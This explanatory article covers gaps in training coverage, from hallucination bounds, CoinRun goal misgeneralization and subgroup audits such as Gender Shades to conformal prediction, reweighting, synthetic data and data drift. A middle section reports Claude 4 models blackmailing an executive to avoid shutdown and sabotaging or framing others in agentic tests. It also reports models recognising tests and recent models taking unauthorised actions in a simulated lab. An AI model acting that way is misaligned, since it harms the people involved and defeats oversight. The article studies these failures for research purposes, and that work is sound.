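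A model is calibrated in this sense if the statements it gives a high probability occur in real text about as often as it predicts. Training on the log loss tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. The bound also assumes that every training statement is true and that each fact can be worded in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect even more false answers where these assumptions fail.

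### How far the bound applies

Two further assumptions are more restrictive. The first is that questions follow the same distribution as the training statements, which is unlikely when people ask questions in many languages. Suppose that 9.9 million birthday statements are in English and 10% of those appear once, while 100,000 are in Swahili and 60% of those appear once. Across both languages, 10.5% appear once. But if the model could not transfer facts between the languages, the expected minimum rate of false answers would be 10% in English and 60% in Swahili. Any transfer would narrow this gap, but a model cannot transfer a local fact that the English text never mentions.

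The other assumption is that the facts are arbitrary, so that none can be predicted from the rest. Many real facts are partly predictable. A surname, for example, gives some indication of where a person comes from. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) trained models on data in which certain family names tended to go with certain personal attributes. The models gave confident false answers that hallucination detection methods missed. Such patterns can make a model's guesses right more often than chance, but they also make its wrong guesses harder to detect.

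A low share of facts that appear once does not guarantee few errors either. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, acknowledge that invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination, even though books and articles are usually mentioned in several places. This is consistent with a lower bound, but it means that something else causes many of those errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of the original 2023 bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about how probabilities are distributed.

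*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship directly. They trained very simple models, which choose each item in a sequence by looking only at the previous one, on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. This rise fits the theory, but it is only half as steep as the informal version suggests. The full bound subtracts a term for miscalibration, which also increased as the share rose.

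Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies. In a dataset where about 28% of facts appeared once, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut T5-Small's false statements by roughly 40%. They think the repetition makes the model overconfident about the facts it has seen most, so it states those more often and guesses less. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased false statements, while repetition at the start of training reduced them by 8–10%.

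A finished chatbot can avoid the bound by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues note that a program never hallucinates if it answers a fixed set of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training can make a model more likely to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give no credit for that answer. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro answer 4,326 factual questions twice and withhold its answer when the two attempts disagreed. The reported scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% of the questions to 9%. Correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank the version that withheld answers lower.

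## What happens when safety training leaves out a kind of situation?

An agent, meaning a model that chooses actions, can also learn a rule that fits all its training data but fails in a situation the data left out. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent on 100,000 levels. The layouts varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so running to the right earned the same reward as looking for the coin.

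When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but doesn't pursue the intended goal. They also tried levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right, which suggests that it had learned to move right rather than to reach the end of the level.

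The agent still picks up many coins by accident because they lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later run in which a trained agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent.

Langosco and colleagues' agent went for the coin much more reliably when 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. In the other 98%, going for the coin and going to its usual location both earn the reward, so only the varied levels favour going for the coin. Variation that covers only some cases can be enough. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed coins anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, and their agent then found coins anywhere in a level. But in a maze game, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the goal over a fairly large area before their agent stopped relying on its usual location.

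### Claude 4 and the missing tool use

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and behave ethically. It can have a gap like the one in CoinRun. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates such a gap in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In 2025, Anthropic had tested these models as agents in fictional companies, with tools for tasks such as sending emails. In one scenario, the model learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's shorter account, also called *Teaching Claude why*. Other scenarios gave the model a chance to sabotage a competing AI's research or frame someone for a crime. Models from other developers also misbehaved in these tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5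 System Card* (2025) notes that the company had never seen Claude do anything comparable in real use.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations:

- The safety training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour.
- The behaviour was a side effect of other training, such as training for coding.
- The safety training had left out this kind of situation, so the model fell back on patterns from pretraining.

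They think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was chat conversations without tools. In their view, the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction often does, with an AI that turns on people.

Several results support this view. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its post-training on a smaller model, using mainly safety data, misaligned acts became slightly less common and then levelled off early. They should have become more common if the safety training had rewarded them. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in the sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if part of the safety training applied only to the character "Claude", though it still misbehaved often under its own name. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misaligned acts,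 although the stories were not specifically about blackmail or situations like the tests.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found independent evidence in *Alignment Pretraining* that text about AI affects how models behave. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of such text. Extra documents about misaligned AIs made misaligned behaviour more common, and extra documents about aligned AIs reduced it from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

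Other researchers have found that safe behaviour in chat often does not carry over to tool use. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), prompts that a model refused in text-only chat led to violations once it had tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six models, which avoided forbidden tool calls in only 11% to 24% of the interactions where they used at least one tool. Neither result shows that missing training data caused the problem.

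The case against the second explanation is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that their improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, but all the tasks in that training were aimed at preventing harm. The scaled-down run also focused on safety data. Neither experiment repeated the extensive reinforcement learning on coding and other skills that could have caused the behaviour as a side effect.

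### Which examples closed the gap?

An obvious remedy was to add examples of the missing situation. Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios resembling the tests, in which an AI could pursue a strong goal by unethical means. They collected the model's responses, kept about 10,000 in which it did not act unethically, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misaligned acts across the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

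The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to be transparent and think carefully about the role of AI, and removed the instructions before training. The model still resisted the temptation to misbehave, but was more likely to discuss its values. In one example, it declines to alter performance data because that would be falsification, and decides to object to the unfair metric through proper channels. Training on the best set of these responses reduced the rate of misaligned acts to about 3%.

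In the most efficient dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. In one conversation, the person in charge of cybersecurity for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to choose a number, asks what caused an earlier outage, and suggests automating only small, reversible measures. The model learned how to give advice from these conversations, but the tests required it to act.

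| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned acts in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, bait refused (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, values discussed (about 29 million tokens) | about 3% |
| More of the same (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, without the final rewriting | 19% |

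The last row comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one step to measure its effect. In the removed step, a new instance of Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave. Without this rewriting, the advice helped little. Removing an earlier step, which improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2%.

These results suggest that a lack of examples was not the whole problem. If it had been, 10,000 close matches should have helped more than conversations about other people's problems. The close matches may have helped less partly because the model had written those responses itself and already resisted the bait in 78% of test runs, so they taught it little new. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining why an action is right teaches principles that carry over to new situations. This is plausible,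 but the rewriting could also have changed the advice itself, and the experiments did not vary the explanations alone.

### Documents, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the patterns the model falls back on. They trained models on stories about admirable AIs and on generated documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and academic papers. The stories could include a character's reasons as well as its actions. A large collection that emphasized stories reduced blackmail from 65% of runs to 19%, which is still almost one in five, even though none of the collection was about the tests. In a separate comparison, blackmail kept falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. The gains lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm.

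In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues changed the safety training itself. The original exercises were mostly chats in which a user made a harmful request. The researchers kept the users' messages but added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools, though the tools were never useful for the request. Training on a mixture of the old and new exercises still reduced misaligned acts faster than training on the old ones alone. The paper calls this effect substantial in its introduction and "small but significant" in its detailed results. Because the researchers changed the tools and the instructions together, the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the tools.

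Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI also reported benefits from broad training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, they trained a model on realistic scenarios meant to encourage beneficial traits, and its behaviour also improved in areas the training had not covered.

### Why a good test score can hide the gap

Suppose the news site tests its filter on 200 comments about football and finds that it misses Swahili insults. The site trains the filter on thousands of similar comments, and the score rises to nearly 100%. The filter may still miss Swahili insults about politics, but the test no longer gives any warning. By training on comments similar to those in the test set, the site broke the condition that test data play no part in building the model, even if none of the 200 was in the training set.

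Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the blackmail test. It took deceptive actions only twice in about 52,000 runs of the tests. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such cases. Similarly, in Kutasov and colleagues' experimental models, training on cases like the tests did not improve results on a broader automated audit, while the small advice dataset produced the best overall score for misaligned behaviour.

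The model may also recognise the test. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 considered the possibility of a test much more often than earlier models, which makes its behaviour in realistic settings harder to predict. The company withheld the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5, the other released model trained on these cases. Anthropic explains in a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison that the model often recognised the tests, so the company did not trust them to represent real situations. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports an experiment that suppressed this recognition inside Sonnet 4.5. Misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognition seems to explain only part of the improvement. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 could also largely distinguish tests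 from real use internally, although this had only modest effects on its behaviour.

Anthropic says Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never blackmailed anyone in the original test. It is hard to say how much of this came from the methods above, because the company changed other parts of its training at the same time. The later models' pretraining data may also have included descriptions of the test. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the test.

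Researchers can look for remaining gaps by testing models in new scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found that recent Claude models still sometimes took unauthorised actions, such as interfering with an experiment in a simulated AI lab. The researchers searched deliberately for failures and ran the scenario 20 times per model, so the results don't show how common such failures are in real use.

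### Do the results hold for other models?

The main evidence comes from one company that trained its own models and designed most of the tests. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tried a similar approach on two openly available Qwen models. They trained the models on documents explaining how an AI should behave, and then on short conversations without tools. In tests with tools, the rate of misaligned acts fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither kind of training alone reduced the rate nearly as much. The result shows that the approach can work on models other than Claude, but the study is not fully independent because Kutasov and other Anthropic researchers took part.

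OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, found much less benefit. Its researchers trained a model on 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AIs, then trained it in mathematics, coding and other reasoning. The documents produced no clear improvement in tests where the model acted as an agent. The researchers left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so they did not test the combination that had worked for Li and colleagues. Their documents also used fictional scenarios rather than explanations of a constitution.

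In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested whether documents can teach a model rules that its later training never demonstrates. They invented a job in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages under a charter of seven rules. The documents described all seven, but the later training examples demonstrated only five. The GLM-4.5-Air model followed the other two rules 19% of the time without the documents and 53% of the time with them. For Gemma 3 27B, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%. The improvement was smaller still when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone applying them.

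Baines and colleagues also trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter and then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same decision. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour the cheapest crew reduced that figure to 13%. As in CoinRun, a few examples that distinguished between the rules had a large effect, but here they taught the model the wrong one. The model still endorsed the charter in ordinary chat about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

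## How can gaps in coverage be found and filled?

A gap is a mismatch between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it will be used on, so the search for gaps starts with a written description of the intended use. For the news site's filter, the description might say that the filter must work on comments under every article, in English, Turkish and Swahili, and misclassify at most 5% of the comments in each language. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 earlier works in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* and ask for this much detail, because evidence that a filter can handle one kind of change, such as spelling mistakes, does not show that it can handle another, such as slang.

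The developers also need a record of where the training comments came from, including their dates, their languages and what was removed in cleaning. Comparing this record with the comments the site expects can reveal some gaps before training. For example, if the site expects 3% of its comments to be in Swahili and the record lists none, the developers know they need to address that gap. In *The Gold in Bias*, Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) distinguish between what a model has learned, what the data contain and what the real setting requires. Testing a model on data from the same collection as its training set compares only the first two.

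The next step is to measure the error rate of each subgroup separately. Maghool and Ceravolo note that the choice of subgroups determines which differences become visible, and that overall figures can contradict the figures for every subgroup. Suppose the filter misclassifies 2% of English comments and 30% of Turkish ones. If 10% of comments are Turkish and the rest are English, its overall error rate is 4.8%. After an update, the rates rise to 3% and 32%, but only 2% of comments are now Turkish. The overall rate falls to 3.6%, although the filter has got worse in both languages.

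### How many test cases does a subgroup need?

If a filter's true error rate is e and the developers test it on n randomly chosen cases, the measured rate will fall within this distance of e about 95% of the time:

margin = 1.96 × √( e × (1 − e) / n )

For a true error rate of 10%, this gives:

| Test cases from the subgroup | Margin | Random cases needed if the subgroup is 2% of the total |
|---|---|---|
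| 50 | ±8.3 points | 2,500 |
| 100 | ±5.9 points | 5,000 |
| 900 | ±2.0 points | 45,000 |

With 50 cases, the filter could easily appear to get 4% or 16% wrong. Even if it got all 50 right, its true error rate could still be almost 6%.

Labelling 900 comments from the subgroup costs much less than labelling 45,000 from the whole site. The developers can still calculate the overall error rate by weighting each subgroup's result by its real share of comments. But they have to choose the 900 at random from within the subgroup. If they find Turkish test comments by searching for well-known insults, they will test the filter on the insults it is most likely to recognise.

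### Gender Shades and later audits

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made subgroup testing widely known. Buolamwini and Gebru examined programs from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that classified faces as male or female. In IJB-A, an existing US government benchmark, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin, as did 86.2% in a second existing benchmark. Only 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. With so few people, an error rate of 35% could be measured only to within about 20 points either way.

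Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They chose these countries for their range of skin types and the high share of women in their parliaments. About 270 of the portraits showed darker-skinned women, which cut the margin of error to about 6 percentage points. The programs misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of these women, but at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

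All three companies released new versions within seven months. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) found that the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of these women. *Saving Face* (2020) reports the same pattern for Clarifai, which was also new to such audits and whose gender classifier had notably larger gaps between groups than its competitors' did. Public testing seems to have improved the products it named without changing the others much. The named companies knew which test they would face again, so part of their improvement may be specific to that test.

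These audits tested finished products, so they could not show that unbalanced training data caused the gaps. Other evidence on the cause is mixed. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites a study in which Muthukumar concluded that skin type itself had little effect on classification. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) describes a Pew Research Center experiment in which every model was more accurate for one gender than the other, even though all were trained on equal numbers of men and women.

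The type of error can suggest whether a gap in the training data caused it. The US standards institute NIST tested face recognition on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people in 2019, and it continues to publish results by age, sex and region of birth. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, failures to match two photographs of the same person depend heavily on image quality, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin. False matches between different people also occur in good photographs, and too few training images of a group can cause them. More training data would be a natural remedy for false matches, but better lighting might do more to prevent missed matches.

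Some gaps are narrowing. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that differences between demographic groups were shrinking in the newest programs that estimate age from a face. Public face datasets have changed less. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) describes an audit of widely used face datasets on a ten-step scale of skin tone. The five darkest tones did not make up a significant share of any dataset, even those built for fairness tests.

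Such audits rely on a program to judge skin tone, which adds errors. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) offers a statistical test for differences between group shares, but its skin-type classifier was at most 65% accurate on celebrity photographs. In *TrustSkin*, Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025) found that about 2% of the faces in a collection of facial expressions had dark skin, and that the usual measure of skin tone may overlook gaps that affect people with dark skin.

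Good test data can also become unavailable. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* explains that the group no longer distributes the parliamentary portraits because European privacy law now protects many of them. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) offer a rough substitute: more than 10,000 images of people who consented to this use.

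### Searching for weak subgroups automatically

Developers can only test the subgroups they think of, so some use a program to search for others. If the site has recorded each comment's language, topic and length, the program can calculate the error rate for every combination and list the highest. Without such records, it can group comments that the model represents with similar numbers, and a person can read the groups with the highest error rates to see what their comments have in common.

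A search over many subgroups will also turn up false alarms. Suppose the filter gets 10% of comments wrong in each of 1,000 subgroups, and the test set has 50 comments from each. By chance, the filter will get at least 20% of the test comments wrong in about 25 subgroups. The developers therefore need fresh comments from the suspect subgroups to check these results.

Measures of data coverage can reveal gaps before they cause errors. The simplest method is to count the examples for each combination of categories, as Ahammed and colleagues did for bird species and visual features. Another is to compare each likely input with the training example most similar to it. The average similarity shows how well the data represent typical cases, while the lowest identifies the most isolated case, which may indicate a gap or just be garbled text.

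How similar two cases appear depends on how the model represents them, and that representation can hide a gap. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, show this with Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. They used a standard vision model's internal representations to choose 20 training images that covered the collection as widely as possible. The chosen images came mainly from the two common combinations of bird and background. Classifiers trained on them were right for 21% to 23% of the images in their worst subgroup, compared with 36% for classifiers trained on randomly chosen images. Balancing waterbirds and landbirds gave 43%, and balancing all four combinations of bird and background gave 67%, but the latter requires knowing each image's background.

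Bai and Zhi's own check for such problems did not detect this one, because the images formed clusters that matched the species labels well. They conclude that no statistic calculated from the features and the available labels can reveal these subgroups. However, the features probably did contain information about the background. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognise the background from the features of the same type of vision model. It scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But the classifier learned from examples with background labels, so finding the subgroups this way would have required someone to suspect that the background mattered.

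### Prediction ranges in Alzheimer's disease

Models that estimate their own uncertainty can have gaps too. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasts of biological markers and test scores in Alzheimer's disease one to four years ahead. Each forecast comes with a range that should contain the true value for, say, 90% of patients. A method called conformal prediction uses the model's errors on patients it did not train on to make the range wide enough for the required share of them. This works on average across all patients, but an overall rate of 90% can combine 92% for most patients with 70% for a small subgroup.

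Zhong and colleagues chose high-risk subgroups in advance, such as people over 80 or those who scored above 4 on CDR-SB, a scale of dementia severity. They made 68 checks, using two collections of patients, two forecasting models and targets of 90% and 95%. They report that the ranges met their targets overall but fell short for the high-risk subgroup in 57 of the 68 checks. In their summary, they attribute all 57 failures to ranges calculated for the whole population. In the detailed results, however, those ranges had a failure rate of 44%, and ranges calculated separately for each subgroup had a rate of 71%, so the 57 probably include failures of either method.

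Some of the failures may also be due to chance. A check counted as failed if the hit rate was more than one point below the target, and in one collection the subgroup with CDR-SB scores above 4 had only 40 test visits. A range with a true hit rate of 90% would fail that check about 37% of the time, even if all the visits were independent. The average shortfall is stronger evidence, at 6.1 points for subgroups defined by genetic risk or disease severity (95% interval 3.3 to 8.9). For demographic subgroups it was zero, although the ranges for people over 80 fell about 5 points short.

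The two standard methods fail for different reasons. A range for the whole population is too narrow for a subgroup whose outcomes are harder to predict, and adding more patients from the same population would not widen it enough. A separate range for each subgroup solves this problem, but a subgroup may have too few patients to set one reliably. If the range is as wide as the largest of n earlier errors, it misses a new patient only when that patient's error is the largest of the n + 1. The hit rate is therefore n / (n + 1), so a subgroup needs at least 9 earlier cases for a 90% target and 19 for 95%.

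Zhong and colleagues trained the model ten times, each time holding out different patients, and used the pooled errors on those patients to set separate ranges. In one set of tests with a target of 95%, the population-wide range had a hit rate of 87.5% for patients with CDR-SB scores above 4, while the separate range had a hit rate of 72.5% without pooling and 95% with it. The pooled range for these patients was 1.6 times as wide as the pooled range for the whole population. Overall, the method brought 91% of the high-risk subgroups up to the target. It still fell short for patients who had both a CDR-SB score above 4 and a genetic risk factor, because a typical range for them was based on only about 12 cases.

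### Collecting and choosing new examples

The most direct way to fill a gap is to collect the missing cases. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* cites Chen and colleagues, who argue that developers should address unfairness caused by small samples by collecting more data, not by constraining the model. For example, the site could invite Swahili speakers to label comments from Swahili forums. But forum comments may differ from those on a news site, so the new test comments should still come from the site.

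If the site has a million unlabelled comments and can pay for 1,000 labels, it has to decide which comments to label. One common approach is to choose those the filter classifies with the least confidence. Another is to score each comment by how useful its label is expected to be and choose the highest-scoring ones. Both can waste money on near-duplicates, because after one of ten almost identical comments has been labelled, labelling the other nine is much less useful.

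Bai and Zhi calculated how much coverage is lost when developers pick examples without considering what the other picks already cover. If the data consist of r equally large groups of similar examples, and the developers pick k examples with a score that is the same for every group, they will cover about r × (1 − (1 − 1/r)^k) groups. With ten groups and ten picks this is 6.5, while picking each example for what it adds to the others covers all ten. A score that favours typical examples does even worse. In one test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, picking the images with the highest scores for expected information gave 22% accuracy, picking at random gave 28%, and recalculating the same score after each pick gave 41%.

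Bai and Zhi found that when the available labels match the natural groups in the data, taking equal numbers from each class was usually enough. If the labels are broader than the groups, they recommend choosing varied examples within each class. But variety alone is a poor guide, because damaged examples are also unusual. When they corrupted 30% of the CIFAR-100 images, methods that select for variety chose corrupted images at least 97% of the time, and accuracy dropped to 1%. Discarding the less typical half of the images beforehand raised accuracy to 39%, but a filter like this could also remove a rare dialect.

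### Reweighting and training for the worst subgroup

Developers who can't get more examples can make the existing ones count for more. If L_g is the average loss in subgroup g, ordinary training minimises the sum of these losses weighted by each subgroup's share of the data. Reweighting replaces the shares with chosen weights, such as equal ones. A stricter method looks only at the subgroup with the highest loss:

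choose f to minimise max( L₁(f), L₂(f), …, L_G(f) )

Throughout training, the GroupDRO algorithm increases the weight of whichever subgroups currently have the highest losses. Of the two filters compared earlier, it would favour the one that gets 3.5% of comments wrong in every language over the one that gets 2% wrong in English and 30% wrong in other languages.

Neither method adds information. If the site has 99,000 English and 1,000 Turkish comments and gives the two languages equal weight, the average loss becomes about as noisy as one from 4,000 equally weighted comments. A large model can also memorise all its training examples, and once its loss is near zero on all of them, the weights have little effect. When training targets the worst subgroup, that subgroup may simply be the one whose labels are most disputed, and its loss will then not fall very far however much weight it gets.

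Octadion and colleagues compared several of these methods on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits where the task was to recognise blond hair. The table gives the accuracy for the worst subgroup with one type of vision model. Some methods retrained only the model's last layer, while others retrained the whole network.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
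| Last layer, ordinary | 51% | 42% |
| Last layer, equal numbers from each subgroup (subsampling) | 63% | 75% |
| Last layer, worst subgroup's loss | 65% | 76% |
| Last layer, a different method with balanced data (DFR) | 81% | 85% |
| Whole network, ordinary | 52% | 40% |
| Whole network, reweighted | 47% | 36% |
| Whole network, worst subgroup's loss | 74% | 47% |

Balancing the data for the last layer worked well here, but reweighting the whole network did not help. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, because Octadion and colleagues used a deliberately simple setup. In earlier published results on Waterbirds, training to minimize the worst subgroup's loss reached 91%, close to DFR's 93%.

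### Does robust training make uncertainty reliable?

Octadion and colleagues compared models mainly to find out whether one that is more accurate for its worst subgroup also gives more reliable uncertainty estimates. Each model returned a set of possible answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. With one threshold for all subgroups, an ordinary model's sets contained the right answer for 89% of all Waterbirds images, but for only 51% of waterbirds on land. Using a separate threshold for each subgroup raised the worst subgroup's rate to 85% without retraining. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) with a shared threshold also reached 85%.

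Across all the settings tested, the choice of training method changed the worst subgroup's hit rate by up to 36 points with a shared threshold, but by no more than 2.4 points with separate ones. This supports the paper's recommendation to fix the thresholds first if the goal is a reliable hit rate. But the design of separate thresholds almost guarantees that result, as Octadion and colleagues acknowledge, and they don't improve the accuracy of the model's best guess. With only two species to choose from, a set that lists both always contains the right answer, and in the example above, the average set for the worst subgroup grew from 1.08 to 1.28 species.

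Separate thresholds also require the developers to know each case's subgroup. Predicting the subgroup from the image worked nearly as well as knowing it in 30 of 34 comparisons. When the cases are people, this could mean guessing their sex or ethnicity without their consent, and Octadion and colleagues advise against using such guesses in decisions about individuals.

### Synthetic data

Developers can also ask a model to write the missing examples, as Anthropic did for much of its added safety training. But the model tends to share the gaps in its own training data. If it has seen few Swahili insults, it may write translations of English insults that no Swahili speaker would use, so people who know the language would have to check them.

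Repeatedly training models on generated data creates another problem. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. They observed what they called model collapse, in which rare kinds of content disappeared first and the later models' output became less and less like the original data.

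Generated data are less likely to erase rare cases when they are added to the old data than when they replace them. Suppose 2 of 200 comments contain a rare insult, and a generator writes 200 new comments, each with the same 1% chance of containing it. The chance that none does is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If the new comments replace the old ones, the insult is then lost for good, and even if it survives, each further round could lose it. If the site adds the new comments to the old, the two real examples always remain. Each new batch is also a smaller part of the total, so it shifts the insult's share by less. If the variance of that share in a single batch counts as 1, all the later rounds together add 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which never exceeds 0.65. With replacement, each of the early rounds adds almost 1.

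In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that in linear regression, the error keeps growing when synthetic data replaces real data, but stays below a fixed limit when synthetic data is added to the real data. They found the same contrast in experiments with language models and image generators.

More recent work suggests that the kind of synthetic text matters as well as the amount. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang and colleagues found that, with large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on ordinary text. These results concern average loss, so they do not show that rephrasing fills gaps; for example, rephrasing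 a collection that has no Swahili comments would not add any.

### Handing the decision to a person

Where data are still scarce, the filter can send comments to a moderator instead of deciding itself. It usually does this when its confidence is below a threshold, which helps only if it tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Suppose the filter gets 50 of 100 Turkish comments right, and its confidence is below the threshold for 30 of those but for only 10 of the ones it gets wrong. It sends these 40 to a moderator and gets only 20 of the remaining 60 right, so its accuracy on the comments it decides falls from 50% to 33%. Jones and colleagues, cited by Octadion and colleagues, found that abstaining can widen the accuracy gap between groups, although it helped every group when the model had been trained to protect the group it did worst on.

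The site could send moderators every comment in a language with few training examples instead of relying on the filter's confidence. If 3% of 10,000 daily comments are in Swahili, moderators would review 300 of them a day, and their decisions would gradually fill the gap in the training data.

People may not use the model's output as the developers expect. Octadion and colleagues describe experiments by Cresswell and colleagues in which people used lists of possible answers to make decisions. Giving every group the same hit rate made outcomes differ more between groups than any other rule they tested, because some groups received longer and less helpful lists. People also need time to decide. A moderator can spend a minute on a comment, but the operator of a self-driving car may have only about a second after the software recognises an emergency, as in the Uber crash.

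## How can a developer tell that the data are out of date?

The news site's filter learned from comments written in 2024 and earlier, and it gives a comment posted in 2026 the same score it would have given two years before. The developers therefore have to look for signs that the data are out of date themselves, and where they should look depends on what has changed.

### Different comments, more abuse or new right answers

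Readers may start commenting on different topics. Suppose 50% of the training comments appeared under articles on politics, 30% under sport and 20% under culture, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. What counts as abuse has not changed, but the filter's overall error rate rises if it makes more mistakes on comments under culture articles than on those under politics articles. Researchers call this change in the mix of comments covariate shift.

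Abuse may also become more common, which is known as label shift. Suppose its share of comments rises from 3% to 6% during an election campaign, while abusive comments look the same as before. The odds of abuse rise from 3/97 to 6/94, a factor of about 2.06, and the odds for each comment should rise by the same factor. A comment that the filter scores at 0.4 should now score 0.58, which is above the site's threshold of 0.5. Developers who know the new share can make this correction without retraining the filter.

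In concept drift, the right answer changes for the same input. For example, the comment "typical turnip" could be harmless in 2024 but abusive in 2026 if people start using "turnip" as a slur in between. A new policy on mocking politicians has the same effect. A filter trained on the old examples then learns the wrong answer, and collecting more of those examples makes the problem worse.

### The population stability index

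A common way to watch for change is the population stability index, which compares the old and new shares of each category:

PSI = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

For the three sections of the site, this gives:

- politics: (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40 / 0.50) ≈ 0.022
- sport: (0.30 − 0.30) × ln(0.30 / 0.30) = 0
- culture: (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30 / 0.20) ≈ 0.041

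The total is about 0.06. By a widely used rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 needs no action and a value above 0.25 indicates a large shift.

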